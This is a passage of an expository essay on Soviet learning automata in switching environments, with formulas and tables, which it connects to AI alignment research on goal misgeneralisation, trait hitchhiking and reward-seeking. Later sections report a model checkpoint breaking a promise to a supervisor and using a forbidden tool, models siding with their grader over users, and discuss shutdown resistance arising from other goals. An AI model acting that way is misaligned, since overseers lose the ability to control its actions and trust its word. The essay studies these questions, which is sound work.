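D = [2nδ/(1 − 2δ)] (a + 1)² cosh ny + (a − 1)² coth(y/2) sinh ny,

a = p/(1 − p), and cosh y = (1 + a)² (1 − δ) / [2a(1 − 2δ)] − 1.

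The table applies it to penalty probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The first row is the stationary case.

| Switching probability δ | Average trials between switches | M at depth 1 | M at depth 2 | M at depth 4 | M at depth 6 | M at depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no switches | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0.256 | 0.251 | 0.250 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.301 | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.259 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.378 | 0.311 | 0.287 | 0.297 | 0.321 |
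| 0.1 | 10 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.414 | 0.435 | 0.457 |

The best depths for the three switching rates are 6, 4 and 2. If the environment switches at all, M returns to 0.5, the coin-tosser's value, as depth grows without limit.

A rough calculation explains the pattern. In the stationary case, the automaton spends a share 1/(1 + 3^n) of its trials on the worse action, and each of these costs it half a penalty more on average than the better action would. Every extra state cuts this loss to about a third. But extra states also make it slower to respond to a switch. An automaton in its deepest state when the environment switches drifts towards the exit by half a state per trial, so it needs about 2n trials to leave and collects about n extra penalties on the way. The two losses add up to roughly

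1/(2 × 3^n) + δn

per trial. This overestimates the loss when switching is fast, but its minimum falls at the same three depths. Since one loss shrinks exponentially with n and the other grows in proportion to it, the best depth grows only with the logarithm of the time between switches. An environment that switches ten times less often calls for about two more states.

Other models also favour a limited memory. *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction* (2022) analyses an agent that tracks a fluctuating environment. There too, the best memory length grows more slowly than the typical time between changes, and infinite memory is best only if the environment never changes.

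A linear tactic automaton with the best depth need not be the best possible machine with that many states. Hellman and Cover's *Comments on Automata in Random Media* (1970) solved Tsetlin's problem of finding the optimal finite automaton for stationary environments, but listed closely related problems with random switching as unsolved. M also does not measure how long an automaton takes to reach its long-run behaviour. Tsertsvadze's *On time of stationary distribution establishment in switching random medium* (1971) set out to estimate this time.

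### How an automaton notices a switch

In the mirror-image environments, a switch raises the penalty probability of the automaton's current action from below 1/2 to above 1/2, which is enough to make the automaton start drifting out. Mackie tested this on his electronic automaton with a depth of 2,048. When he regularly swapped penalty probabilities of 15/16 and 1/16, the machine began moving towards the other action as soon as the swap came. When he swapped 3/16 and 1/16, it kept the same action throughout, because both probabilities were below 1/2 and rewards kept pushing it deeper even when it was on the worse action.

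Krylov's automaton has this weakness in every environment. In Mackie's version, it treats half its penalties as rewards, so an action with a penalty probability of 15/16 has the same effect as one with a penalty probability of 15/32, and the automaton drifts deeper into that action's states. Mackie ran a Krylov automaton of depth 2,045 in an environment that kept swapping penalty probabilities of 0 and 15/16 between actions, and it never changed its action. He judged that it switched too slowly to be practical. The randomness that removed one of Tsetlin's conditions also made the automaton more dependent on a stable environment.

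Mackie's own design treats only some penalties as rewards, in a proportion that depends on the midpoint between the two penalty probabilities. In a (0.9, 0.6) maze, the midpoint is 0.75, and the automaton steps back after a penalty with probability 1/(2 × 0.75) = 2/3. The two actions then have effective penalty probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, on either side of 1/2. The automaton can therefore settle on the better action and still leave promptly after a swap, but unlike Tsetlin's automaton, it requires the midpoint to be known.

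None of these mirror-image tests includes a change that improves only the action the automaton is not using. Suppose that the penalty probability in a maze is 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, that an automaton of depth 4 has settled on the left, and that the probability on the right then falls to 0. Nothing changes on the left, where an average visit lasts 425 trials, so the automaton may go hundreds of trials before it tries the right again. In the swapped environments, the other action improves only when the current one gets worse, so the automaton does not need to check the other action while the current one stays good.

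### The variable-structure automaton

A designer who doesn't know δ cannot use Tsetlin's formula. One remedy is to let the automaton find its own rule for changing state. In *On the behavior of stochastic automata with a variable structure*, Varshavsky and Vorontsova (1963) introduced an automaton whose transition probabilities change in response to rewards and penalties.

Varshavsky and Pospelov explain the new automaton with a four-state example. It takes action 1 in states 1 and 2, and action 2 in states 3 and 4. It has two matrices of transition probabilities, one used after a reward and the other after a penalty, each with a row for every current state and a column for every next state. An ordinary linear tactic automaton of depth 2 also has two such matrices, but each row contains a single 1 and three 0s, and these values never change. In the new automaton every entry starts at 0.25,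 so at first it moves between states at random.

Suppose the automaton is in state 1, takes action 1 and gets a reward. It picks its next state using row 1 of the reward matrix and moves to state 4. There it takes action 2 and gets a penalty. It therefore lowers the probability of the move from 1 to 4 in that row from 0.25 to 0.22, and raises the other three probabilities to 0.26 so that the row still adds up to 1. Because it got a penalty, it picks its next state using row 4 of the penalty matrix. Suppose it stays in state 4 and gets another penalty. Row 4 of the penalty matrix then becomes (0.26, 0.26, 0.26, 0.22). A reward would have made the latest move more likely.

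The automaton can thus learn Simon's missing rule, which is to change its action after a reward and keep it after a penalty. Varshavsky and Pospelov quote an early article on these machines, according to which the penalty is lowest "when yesterday's sins are rewarded and when yesterday's sins remain sins", that is, when δ is near 1 or near 0.

The rule in the example is linear because the size of the change is fixed at 0.03. In experiments with stationary environments, linear rules did not reliably produce the designs of Krinsky or Robbins. Nonlinear rules turned the initially flat matrices into matrices of 0s and 1s, which described automata that do well in such environments.

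Narendra and Thathachar give a simplified version of the nonlinear rule for two actions, which adjusts the probabilities of the actions instead of the moves between states. If x is the probability of action 1, each trial changes it by ax(1 − x), where a is a small constant. A reward makes the action just taken more likely and a penalty makes it less likely. The average change in x per trial is therefore

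ax(1 − x) [x(1 − 2p_1) − (1 − x)(1 − 2p_2)].

If p_1 is below 1/2 and p_2 above it, the bracket is always positive, so x tends to rise towards 1. If both are below 1/2, the result depends on the starting point. With penalty probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, the bracket is positive only if x is above 1/3, so an unlucky early run can lead the learner to the worse action. The one-half condition therefore matters in this design too. The factor x(1 − x) also makes the steps very small near 0 and 1. With a = 0.1, a trial changes x by 0.025 at x = 0.5 but only by about 0.001 at x = 0.99, so a learner that has settled responds slowly to a switch.

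The main evidence for switching environments comes from simulation. A variable-structure automaton with eight states ran in an environment for which the best linear tactic automaton has depth 2. Its average penalty quickly came close to that automaton's and then slowly approached the same value. Varshavsky and Pospelov call this a fundamental result and say that the variable-structure automaton finds the optimum by itself. They limit the result to switching between environments where a linear tactic automaton behaves expediently in each one. The eight-state automaton must also adjust two matrices of 64 probabilities, whereas the depth-2 automaton needs only four states and adjusts nothing.

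Mackie solved the same problem with a simpler design. He added a second learner that measured the average penalty at one memory depth and at the next one up, then moved towards whichever depth had the lower penalty. It could choose depths from 1 to 16 and tended to settle slightly above the best one, because M rises more gently on that side. It was slow because it had to measure each depth at least twice on the way. The arrangement works because the second learner's own environment is stationary as long as the switching rate stays the same. The design therefore assumes a constant switching rate instead of constant penalty probabilities.

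*VDHLA* (2023), a later design with variable depth, continues this line of work. The paper also discusses a seemingly simpler solution: giving each environment its own sub-automaton, which learns only while that environment is active. This requires knowing at every moment which environment is active, information the basic automaton lacks. Each sub-automaton would also get few chances to learn.

### Periodic environments

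If the environment changes on a fixed timetable, a clock can replace much of the learning. Varshavsky and Pospelov imagine a driver who has two routes to work and learns to take the slower one on Wednesdays and Fridays, when lorries often jam the faster one. They use this example to illustrate the variable-structure automaton, but the driver also knows what day it is, information the automaton doesn't have.

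Varshavsky, Meleshina and Tsetlin (1965) studied such environments in *Behavior of automata in periodic random media and the problem of synchronization*. Narendra and Thathachar describe a method for an environment that repeats every T trials. The designer installs T automata that take turns, so each acts once per cycle and always in the same stationary environment. Two automata of depth 1 would solve Simon's problem this way. One would attend only weddings and the other only funerals, and each would get at most one penalty.

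The method fails if the designer has the wrong period. With three automata instead of two, each would alternate between weddings and funerals, and all three would fall into Simon's cycle of constant penalties. For an unknown period with a known upper limit, Narendra and an associate put another automaton above the others. It chooses one of the possible periods, runs the corresponding set of automata for a cycle, and takes their average result as its own reward or penalty. In simulations, it settled on the true period.

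### People and rats in a changing world

Alekseev, Zalkind and Kushnarev also changed the probabilities in their experiment where people pressed buttons for clicks. After 75 to 100 presses, they swapped the two buttons' click probabilities without telling the subject, then ran another session of the same length. People were rewarded on 72 per cent of trials, compared with 62 per cent when the probabilities stayed fixed. The click probabilities were again 0.8 and 0.2, so people must have pressed the better button on about 87 per cent of trials, up from 70 per cent.

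Varshavsky and Pospelov call this paradoxical and leave it unexplained. They add that the subjects came within one per cent of a linear tactic automaton of the best depth. Tsetlin's formula gives a slightly higher benchmark, about 76 per cent at depth 3, if switches come at random about once in 87 presses.

A British experiment suggests one explanation. *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems* (Gaines, 1974) describes a box with two keys and two lamps, in which subjects had to press the key under the lamp that was about to light. The lamps lit at random, but none of the subjects recognised this, and most built elaborate theories. One behavioural scientist was more than 20 ahead after half an hour, explored other strategies, lost the lead, and concluded that the box was modelling his strategy to outwit him. The Soviet subjects may likewise have lost clicks in the fixed environment by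 looking for a pattern that wasn't there, whereas the changing environment did have a pattern to find. This is only a guess, because the two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as the number of subjects or how much practice they had.

There is better evidence that rats adjust their memory to the rate of change. In *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment* (2017), three rats trained in an environment that changed on average once every two seconds, then in one that never changed, then in the first again, with at least 25 daily sessions in each. The researchers estimated how quickly each rat discounted older evidence and found that the rats rapidly lengthened their memory in the static environment. Rats in an environment that changed half as often as another also discounted old evidence about half as strongly. They adjusted their memory as Mackie's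 second learner did, though the experiment doesn't imply that they used a similar mechanism.

### An environment that defeats any given machine

Switching environments change regardless of what the automaton does. In 1971 E. Mark Gold and Brian Gaines independently studied environments that respond to the learner's actions. They asked whether one finite machine could succeed in every environment where success is possible.

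*Memory Minimisation in Control with Stochastic Automata* (Gaines) describes a version of the control problem in which a regulator sends one action at a time to an unknown system and receives a 1 if the system is in an acceptable state and a 0 if it is not. The aim is to bring the signal to 1 and keep it there. The problem is solvable if, from every state of the system, some sequence of actions achieves this. Gold and Gaines proved that no deterministic machine with finitely many states solves every solvable problem of this kind. For any number n, there is a single finite system on which every deterministic regulator with n states or fewer fails.

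The proof uses the fact that a deterministic regulator with n states must eventually repeat itself while the system sends only 0s. It visits at most n different states before returning to an earlier one, and from then on its actions form a cycle. The system sends 0 for the first 2n steps and records the regulator's actions, which is enough to identify the cycle. It then keeps sending 0 as long as the regulator repeats the cycle, and would change permanently to 1 the first time the regulator departed from it. The regulator never does, although any other action at any later point would solve the problem at once. Gaines calls such a system a *frustration automaton*. Simon's alternating weddings and funerals have a similar effect on a depth-1 automaton, because they penalise the exact sequence of actions it produces.

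A random machine with only two states succeeds. In its searching state, it picks an action at random and has an even chance of moving to its resting state, whatever the signal. In the resting state, it takes a fixed neutral action, staying there while the signal is 1 and returning to searching when the signal is 0. With probability 1, it eventually finds a sequence of actions that brings the system to a state where the neutral action alone keeps the signal at 1.

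Gold found a deterministic solution, but it needs memory that can grow without limit. Gaines (1974) compares the two results and concludes that randomness can replace unbounded memory. He likens the choice to levelling a bowl of sand, either by pushing down individual grains according to a plan or by tapping the bowl.

The random machine succeeds only because it has unlimited time and every state still has a route to success, so it can recover from any mistake. If one wrong action could destroy the system, trying actions at random would be a poor way to control it. A guarantee for all environments that are "solvable" in this sense does not cover environments where some errors are permanent.

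### Three forms of misspecification

*Environment misspecification* is a mismatch between the environments a learner was designed for, or proved to work in, and the one it operates in. It covers three failures that need different remedies.

The environment may violate a condition of the theorem that justified the design. This happens when a linear tactic automaton is placed in a maze with both penalty probabilities above 1/2, or when a deterministic regulator faces a frustration automaton. Adjusting the memory depth solves neither problem, so the designer needs another kind of machine. The form of the signal can also matter. In *Behavior of Finite Automata under Three Types of Responses*, Pal'tsev (1975) let the environment respond with indifference as well as reward or penalty, and found that the structure of the environment then determines whether active or passive behaviour serves the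 automaton better.

Alternatively, the designer may have chosen the right kind of machine but assumed the wrong rate of change. A depth of 6 is best in the table's environment if the environment switches once in 1,000 trials. If it switches once in 10 instead, an automaton of depth 6 has M = 0.435, whereas one of depth 2 has M = 0.385. The opposite mistake raises M by about as much, since an automaton of depth 2 has M = 0.301 in the slower environment, where one of depth 6 has M = 0.256. A learner that tunes its own memory can correct such errors if the rate of change stays steady for long enough.

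A different failure occurs when the reward signal measures the wrong thing. Suppose that the designer of a maze wants to keep the rat-machine from damage but uses shocks as the penalty. Going right brings a shock with probability 0.1 and damage with probability 0.5, while going left brings a shock with probability 0.4 and damage with probability 0.05. As the automaton gets better at avoiding shocks, it suffers more damage. A machine that chose at random would suffer damage on 27.5 per cent of trials. The depth-1 automaton goes right four times out of five and suffers damage on 41 per cent. At depth 4, it almost always goes right and suffers damage on 49.9 per cent.

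Tsetlin's school studied violated conditions and wrong rates of change at length. It could not express a wrong signal, because it judged an automaton by M, the share of trials with a penalty, and defined the penalty as what the automaton should avoid. An automaton with the wrong depth gets more penalties than it should, and a second learner like Mackie's can detect and reduce them. In the damaging maze, however, M falls as damage rises, so the same second learner would choose a greater depth. The designer would discover this fault only by measuring damage separately. Learned goals that generalise wrongly are a further difficulty, since they can arise even when the signal is correct.

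### Recent work on changing environments

Reinforcement learning now has a large literature on non-stationary environments. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Amiri and Magnússon, 2025) comes closest to the Soviet set-up. Its environment switches among a finite set of environments according to hidden probabilities, and the learner observes only an outer state. With only one outer state and a yes-or-no reward, this is exactly Tsetlin's switching environment.

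They prove that, in the long run, the switching is equivalent to a single stationary environment, a weighted average of the hidden ones. They also prove that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, converges to the best behaviour for this average. Narendra and Thathachar pointed out a similar reduction in 1974 for environments that switch much faster than the learner converges. But convergence to the average does not guarantee good performance. The average of (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) is (0.5, 0.5), where every choice is equally good and M = 0.5. When the environment switches once in 10 trials, Tsetlin's automaton of depth 2 has M = 0.385, because it follows the switches instead of averaging over them.

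Other recent papers describe the same phenomenon as the Soviet simulations, but with different models and formulas. They often measure change by a *variation budget*, which *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the total change in rewards and in the environment's behaviour over the whole run. The budget covers gradual drift as well as sudden switches, whereas Tsetlin's formula covers only random switches between two mirror images. The logarithmic rule for memory depth therefore does not apply, but memory must still be matched to the rate of change. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use the web while their environment changes, includes a theorem about a learner that uses only a window of recent experience. The best window length depends on the variation budget, much as the best n depends on δ, and the designer must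 know the budget before the run.

*Tracking Drift* (2026) deals with learners that get a bonus for varying their actions. When the environment changes over time, a fixed bonus can make the learner too random or too slow to adapt, so the proposed method adjusts the bonus to the amount of change. Mackie's second learner adjusted its memory depth for the same reason. The modern method has a mathematical bound on its losses, while the evidence for Mackie's controller came from measurements on one circuit.

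The newest results also qualify the claim that a variable-structure automaton finds the optimum by itself. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) separates learners that are given the variation budget in advance from those that must adapt without it. For environments in which a neglected action may improve without the learner seeing it, the paper proves a trade-off between the learner's loss while nothing changes and its possible loss if the action improves. The learner loses reward whenever it checks a neglected action that is no better, but it will miss the improvement if it doesn't check. This trade-off does not arise in Tsetlin's mirror-image environments, so the eight-state automaton's success there does not contradict the theorem.

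This work has no counterpart to the damaging maze either. The automaton that almost always turns right has very low regret, although it is damaged on half its trials.

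## Whether a penalty-avoiding automaton has a goal

People naturally say that the rat-machine is trying to avoid shocks. Tsetlin's test for expedient behaviour makes part of this claim measurable by comparing the machine's average penalty with the average penalty from choosing actions by coin toss. The test uses only a record of actions and penalties, so a rat, a person pressing the buttons and an electronic counter can all pass it, whatever goes on inside them.

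Goal-seeking in this sense comes in degrees. One simple way to score it is to divide a machine's improvement over the coin-tosser by the largest improvement possible, so the coin-tosser scores 0 and a perfect performer scores 1. In the (0.9, 0.4) maze, linear tactic automata of depth 1, 2 and 4 score 0.38, 0.67 and 0.88. But the score depends on the environment as well as the machine. Among Simon's alternating weddings and funerals, the depth-1 automaton scores −1, because it does worse than the coin-tosser by as much as a perfect performer does better.

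Varshavsky and Pospelov give the example of a fox with meat to spare. In the wild, the fox digs a pit, puts the meat at the bottom and buries it, which looks like planning for when food is short. In a zoo, a well-fed fox scratches at the concrete floor of its cage, lays the meat on the spot and then ignores it, although the meat is in plain view. The movements are the same in both places, but they store food only in the wild.

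### What the average penalty leaves out

A machine can have a low average penalty without even responding to penalties. A broken machine that can only go left has an average penalty M of 0.4 in the (0.9, 0.4) maze, which is lower than a linear tactic automaton of any finite depth can achieve.

Suppose instead that the right passage always gives a shock and the left one never does. Once the broken machine and two linear tactic automata, of depth 1 and depth 2, have run in this maze long enough to settle, all three go left every time, so their average penalty is 0. The table shows what happens to them if the maze then changes.

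| Machine | M in the original maze | M if the sides swap once, for good | M if the sides swap on every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck on "left" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Linear tactic, depth 1 | 0 | 0, after one shock | 1 |
| Linear tactic, depth 2 | 0 | 0, after two shocks | 0.5 |

Nobody could tell the three apart by their behaviour in the original maze. A single swap exposes the broken machine, but under constant swapping it behaves like the depth-2 automaton, which also goes left on every trial. Tsetlin dealt with this by asking how an automaton performs in every stationary environment, a test the broken machine fails. But this is still a test of behaviour, and different mechanisms can pass it.

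An observer can also infer a mechanism far more complex than the real one. Gaines considered an observer who assumes that a system is deterministic and always chooses the smallest deterministic machine that fits the record so far. If the system is random, the expected size of the observer's model after N observations can be at least N − log₂N − 1 states. After 1,000 observations of a random machine with only two states, the observer may therefore expect to need about 989 states, and the model does little more than store the record. Gaines also cites Albritton's remark that he would be readier to apply human terms to a robot if part of its program were random. By that standard, human terms suit Krylov's automaton, which tosses a coin after every penalty, better than Tsetlin's.

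### An automaton that tries to stay alive

Varshavsky and Pospelov also describe an automaton that can die, based on a moth hunted by a bat. The bat finds its prey by the echoes of its high-frequency calls, which the moth can hear. If the calls are faint, the moth turns back, climbs or dives. If they are loud, they saturate its hearing and it flies chaotically, with loops, sharp turns and falls on folded wings. In experiments, chaotic flight saved the moth's life 70 per cent of the time.

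The model treats each way of flying as an environment with its own probabilities. In level flight, for example, the bat locates the moth with probability 0.3, keeps it in sight with probability 0.8 and catches it with probability 0.95. The automaton cannot change these probabilities, but it can move to an environment with different ones by changing how it flies. In the switching environments, by contrast, something outside the automaton caused the changes.

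The general version has three living states and three in which the automaton is dead. A rule d gives, for each living state i, the environment d(i) that the automaton moves to. Let L_i be the number of steps it can expect to live, starting from state i. Then

L_i = 1 + Σ_j π_ij(d(i)) L_j,

where the sum covers the living states j, and π_ij(d(i)) is the probability of going from state i to state j in the chosen environment. The 1 counts the present step. The dead states add nothing, because no steps follow them.

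A smaller example with invented numbers shows why finding the best rule takes some calculation. Let L_1 and L_2 be the moth's expected remaining lifetime, in steps, when the bat has not seen it and when the bat has located it. Suppose the bat locates an unseen moth with probability 0.1 on each step, so L_1 = 10 + L_2. If a located moth turns away, the bat kills it with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it, so L_2 = 1 + 0.6 L_1, which gives L_2 = 17.5. If the moth flies chaotically instead, the bat kills it with probability 0.2, keeps track of it with probability 0.7 and loses it with probability 0.1, which gives L_2 = 10. Chaotic flight halves the immediate danger but keeps the moth near the bat, so a moth that looked only one step ahead would choose it and on average die sooner.

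With three living states and three environments, there are 27 possible rules. Varshavsky and Pospelov find the best one with a modified form of dynamic programming, Richard Bellman's method of choosing each action by the value of the states it leads to. The best rule is to choose environment 3 (chaotic flight, for the moth) in states 1 and 2, and environment 2 (a dive or climb) in state 3. An automaton following it can expect to live 15.47 steps from state 1, 15.23 from state 2 and 13.92 from state 3, about one and a half times as long as one that never changes environment. If the risk of death were the same on every step, this would mean cutting it from roughly 10 per cent to 6.5 per cent. The figures do not quite describe the moth, because the solution includes a choice in state 1, where the moth cannot change its flight.

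The automaton that follows this rule is a table with three entries. It does not need to estimate danger, because the calculation that produced the table already accounted for future danger. That calculation also requires the transition probabilities, which a learning automaton in Tsetlin's mazes never receives.

The moth maximises survival because its designers chose to count steps alive. Alignment researchers worry about a system that is given some other task and resists shutdown because it could not finish the task if it were off. The same recursion could express this if it counted something else. Suppose the moth in the smaller case eats one meal on every step it spends unseen and none while the bat has it located, and the designer counts only meals. An unseen moth can then expect 25 meals if it turns away when located and 15 if it flies chaotically. The best rule is again the one that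 keeps the moth alive longer, although survival is not part of the objective. Varshavsky and Pospelov did not make this change, so their model does not show self-preservation arising from another goal.

### Learning the wrong thing from the right reward

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system stays competent under new conditions but pursues the wrong learned goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, which Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues described in 2022. A program playing a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin, but learned to run to the right through the level instead. The coin lay at the right-hand end during training, so both behaviours earned the same reward. As with the three machines in the original maze, only a change of environment could show the difference.

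A newer experiment varied how often the wrong habit, agreeing with a suggested answer, earned reward. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question came with an answer that another person had supposedly suggested. The model was rewarded for a correct answer, whether or not it agreed with the suggestion. In different runs the suggestion was correct with probability 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 0.90, and control runs had no suggestions. The researchers ran each version three times. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update, and the model answered each question eight times.

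They then tested the models on 512 questions, pairing each with two different wrong suggestions. This let them measure how much more often a model chose a wrong answer when somebody had suggested it. Models whose training suggestions had been correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

A linear tactic automaton would also pick up this habit. Its two actions would be taking the suggestion and guessing. If suggestions are correct half the time, the penalty probability is 0.5 for taking the suggestion and 0.75 for guessing, and an automaton of depth 4 takes the suggestion on 80 per cent of trials. The language model could also do the sum, but that works better only if it usually gets the sum right.

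### How a trait spreads without a reward

Soubki and colleagues call the spread of such habits *trait hitchhiking*. They describe it with the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to track how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Give every possible answer a score s for how far it shows the trait, and let T be the model's average score. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

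change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs],

where Cov is the covariance, E is the average over the model's answers before the update, and Δs is any change in an answer's own score. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, Δs is zero, because an answer that follows a suggestion does so whichever version of the model wrote it.

For example, suppose a model follows the suggestion in 20 per cent of its answers, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 and of all others by 0.95. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of such answers rises from 20 to 24 per cent. The calculation does not depend on why the probabilities changed. The reward may have gone to correct answers, and the trait of following the suggestion may have spread only because it was more common among them.

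The researchers first tested this on a simple table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. They rewarded a hidden quality of each action and gave some actions a trait that did not affect the reward. The trait became more common where it tended to go with high quality and rarer where it tended to go with low quality. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with.

The same algebra applies to the variable-structure automaton. In the nonlinear rule for two actions, each trial changes the probability x of action 1 by ax(1 − x). If the trait is "takes action 1", then x(1 − x) is its variance. At x = 0 the variance is zero, so no amount of reward can bring the action back. The match is exact because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any change in probabilities, but for the same reason the equation alone cannot predict those changes. Soubki and colleagues calculate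 ω for each update from the model's probabilities before and after it, so the close agreement between their estimates and the measured changes mainly shows that their sampling works.

Hitchhiking doesn't require a language model either. If a bell hung in the left passage of the (0.9, 0.4) maze, a coin-tosser would ring it on half its trials and an automaton of depth 4 would ring it on 94 per cent, although the automaton cannot hear the bell and no penalty depends on it.

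Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the scoring process rewards and then doing that.

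To see why, suppose training consists of 1,000 trials. If they all take place in one environment, a habit suited to it can earn a reward every time. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, a habit suited to only one of them can earn at most 10 rewards, while a strategy that works everywhere can still earn 1,000. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of this kind, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity is needed, and the boundary is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. The toy model shows that the argument is coherent, but experiments are needed to find out whether real training works this way.

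### Testing for reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model that earns high rewards purely by habit does not count. No Tsetlin automaton is a reward-seeker by this definition, however low its average penalty.

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained the model further on them. The documents described what somebody preferred but never showed AI models acting on those preferences, so the model could not simply copy the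 behaviour.

One party's preference was not enough. In early trials, a model that learned of one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones, while the other copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, then

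gap = R(grader prefers double, users single) − R(grader prefers single, users double).

A positive gap means the model agrees with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that they could still detect an effect on behaviour that was already very common or very rare.

They checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party for all three. In the comparison between the grader and users, the grader-pleasing version showed a gap of 81 percentage points on one feature of coding style. The method did less well with the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three other sets of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, because the original model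 already favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. A general increase in the documents' influence would have affected both kinds of conflict. The shift toward the grader was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests, and the researchers don't know why.

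The most striking result comes from a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint did so 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint had broken its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest, but a belief about the grader could make it keep its word.

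Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The effect does not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and found no such rise. This was one person's course project, but it counts against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking. If the diversity argument is right, the range of tasks in training could explain the difference. Nobody has yet tested this by varying only the range of tasks in o3's or Olmo's training.

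### What reward alone can select

A sceptic could argue that the Soviet automata are irrelevant to AI alignment because they contain nothing that could be a misaligned goal. A linear tactic automaton of depth 4 with two actions has eight states, and none of them represents a shock, a future or a preferred outcome. Anyone can read its whole rule in a minute. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes describing language models by the computations inside them that influence their actions and that gain or lose influence through selection. The linear tactic automaton has only one such computation, which Tsetlin wrote and which penalties cannot change. On this view, when the automaton in the damaging maze ruins itself by avoiding shocks, the designer's choice of signal is at fault.

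The automata are useful for comparison because reward and penalty can produce everything they do without any representation of a goal. They persist with an action after it stops being rewarded, take a suggestion that is right half the time, and ring a bell they cannot hear. If a trained model behaves similarly, the behaviour alone is not evidence that the model wants anything. The program that ran past the coin may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, or a set of rewarded habits for getting past obstacles while moving right.

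The promise-breaking result is harder to explain as habit. The two copies of the late checkpoint received no reward or penalty for keeping or breaking promises during training on the documents. They differed only in the information their documents contained about the grader and the company's leadership, yet one broke promises almost ten times as often as the other. A linear tactic automaton can change its action only after a penalty for that action, so a description of the maze could not change its behaviour in this way.

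But the comparison does not limit what reward can select in a larger system. In most of Tsetlin's designs, the rule for responding to rewards is fixed, and the automaton learns only which action to choose. In the variable-structure automaton, rewards and penalties shape the rule itself, and with nonlinear updating they produced rules that do well in stationary environments. So even in a machine with a handful of states, selection can produce a way of responding to reward that nobody programmed. The o3 run started from a language model that had already learned from text what graders, tests and promises are, so reward had far more to select from.

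## Automata that play games without knowing it

To study groups, Tsetlin let several automata act at the same time. Each follows the rule it would follow alone in a maze and receives only its own rewards and penalties as signals. Varshavsky and Pospelov stress that an automaton cannot distinguish the other players from the rest of its environment or detect that they exist.

*The Tsetlin Machine* (2018), which presents a pattern recognition method built from automata games, explains that a designer defines such a game by choosing one reward probability for every automaton and every combination of actions. Ten automata with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, so their game needs 10,240 probabilities. Analysing the game is harder, because the next step depends on the internal state of every player. At depth 4 each automaton has eight states, so ten automata have 8^10 joint states, which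 is over a billion. Volkonskii (1965), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Behavior of Elementary Automata in a Game*, found that if the memories are deep, a random process over the actions alone approximately describes the game. For the ten automata, this reduces the number of states from over a billion to 1,024.

While the other players keep their actions, each automaton is in an ordinary stationary environment. When another player changes its action, the environment switches. Unlike in the earlier experiments, an automaton's own choices help cause these switches, because they affect whether the other players are rewarded or penalized.

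### Two automata with opposed interests

Krylov and Tsetlin studied zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, in detail in *On games for automata* (1963). In the automaton version, one automaton gets a reward on each trial and the other gets a penalty. The table gives two invented examples. Automaton A chooses up or down, automaton B chooses left or right, and the numbers are A's chance of getting the reward.

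| Actions of A and B | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| up, left | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| up, right | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| down, left | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| down, right | 0.2 | 0.9 |

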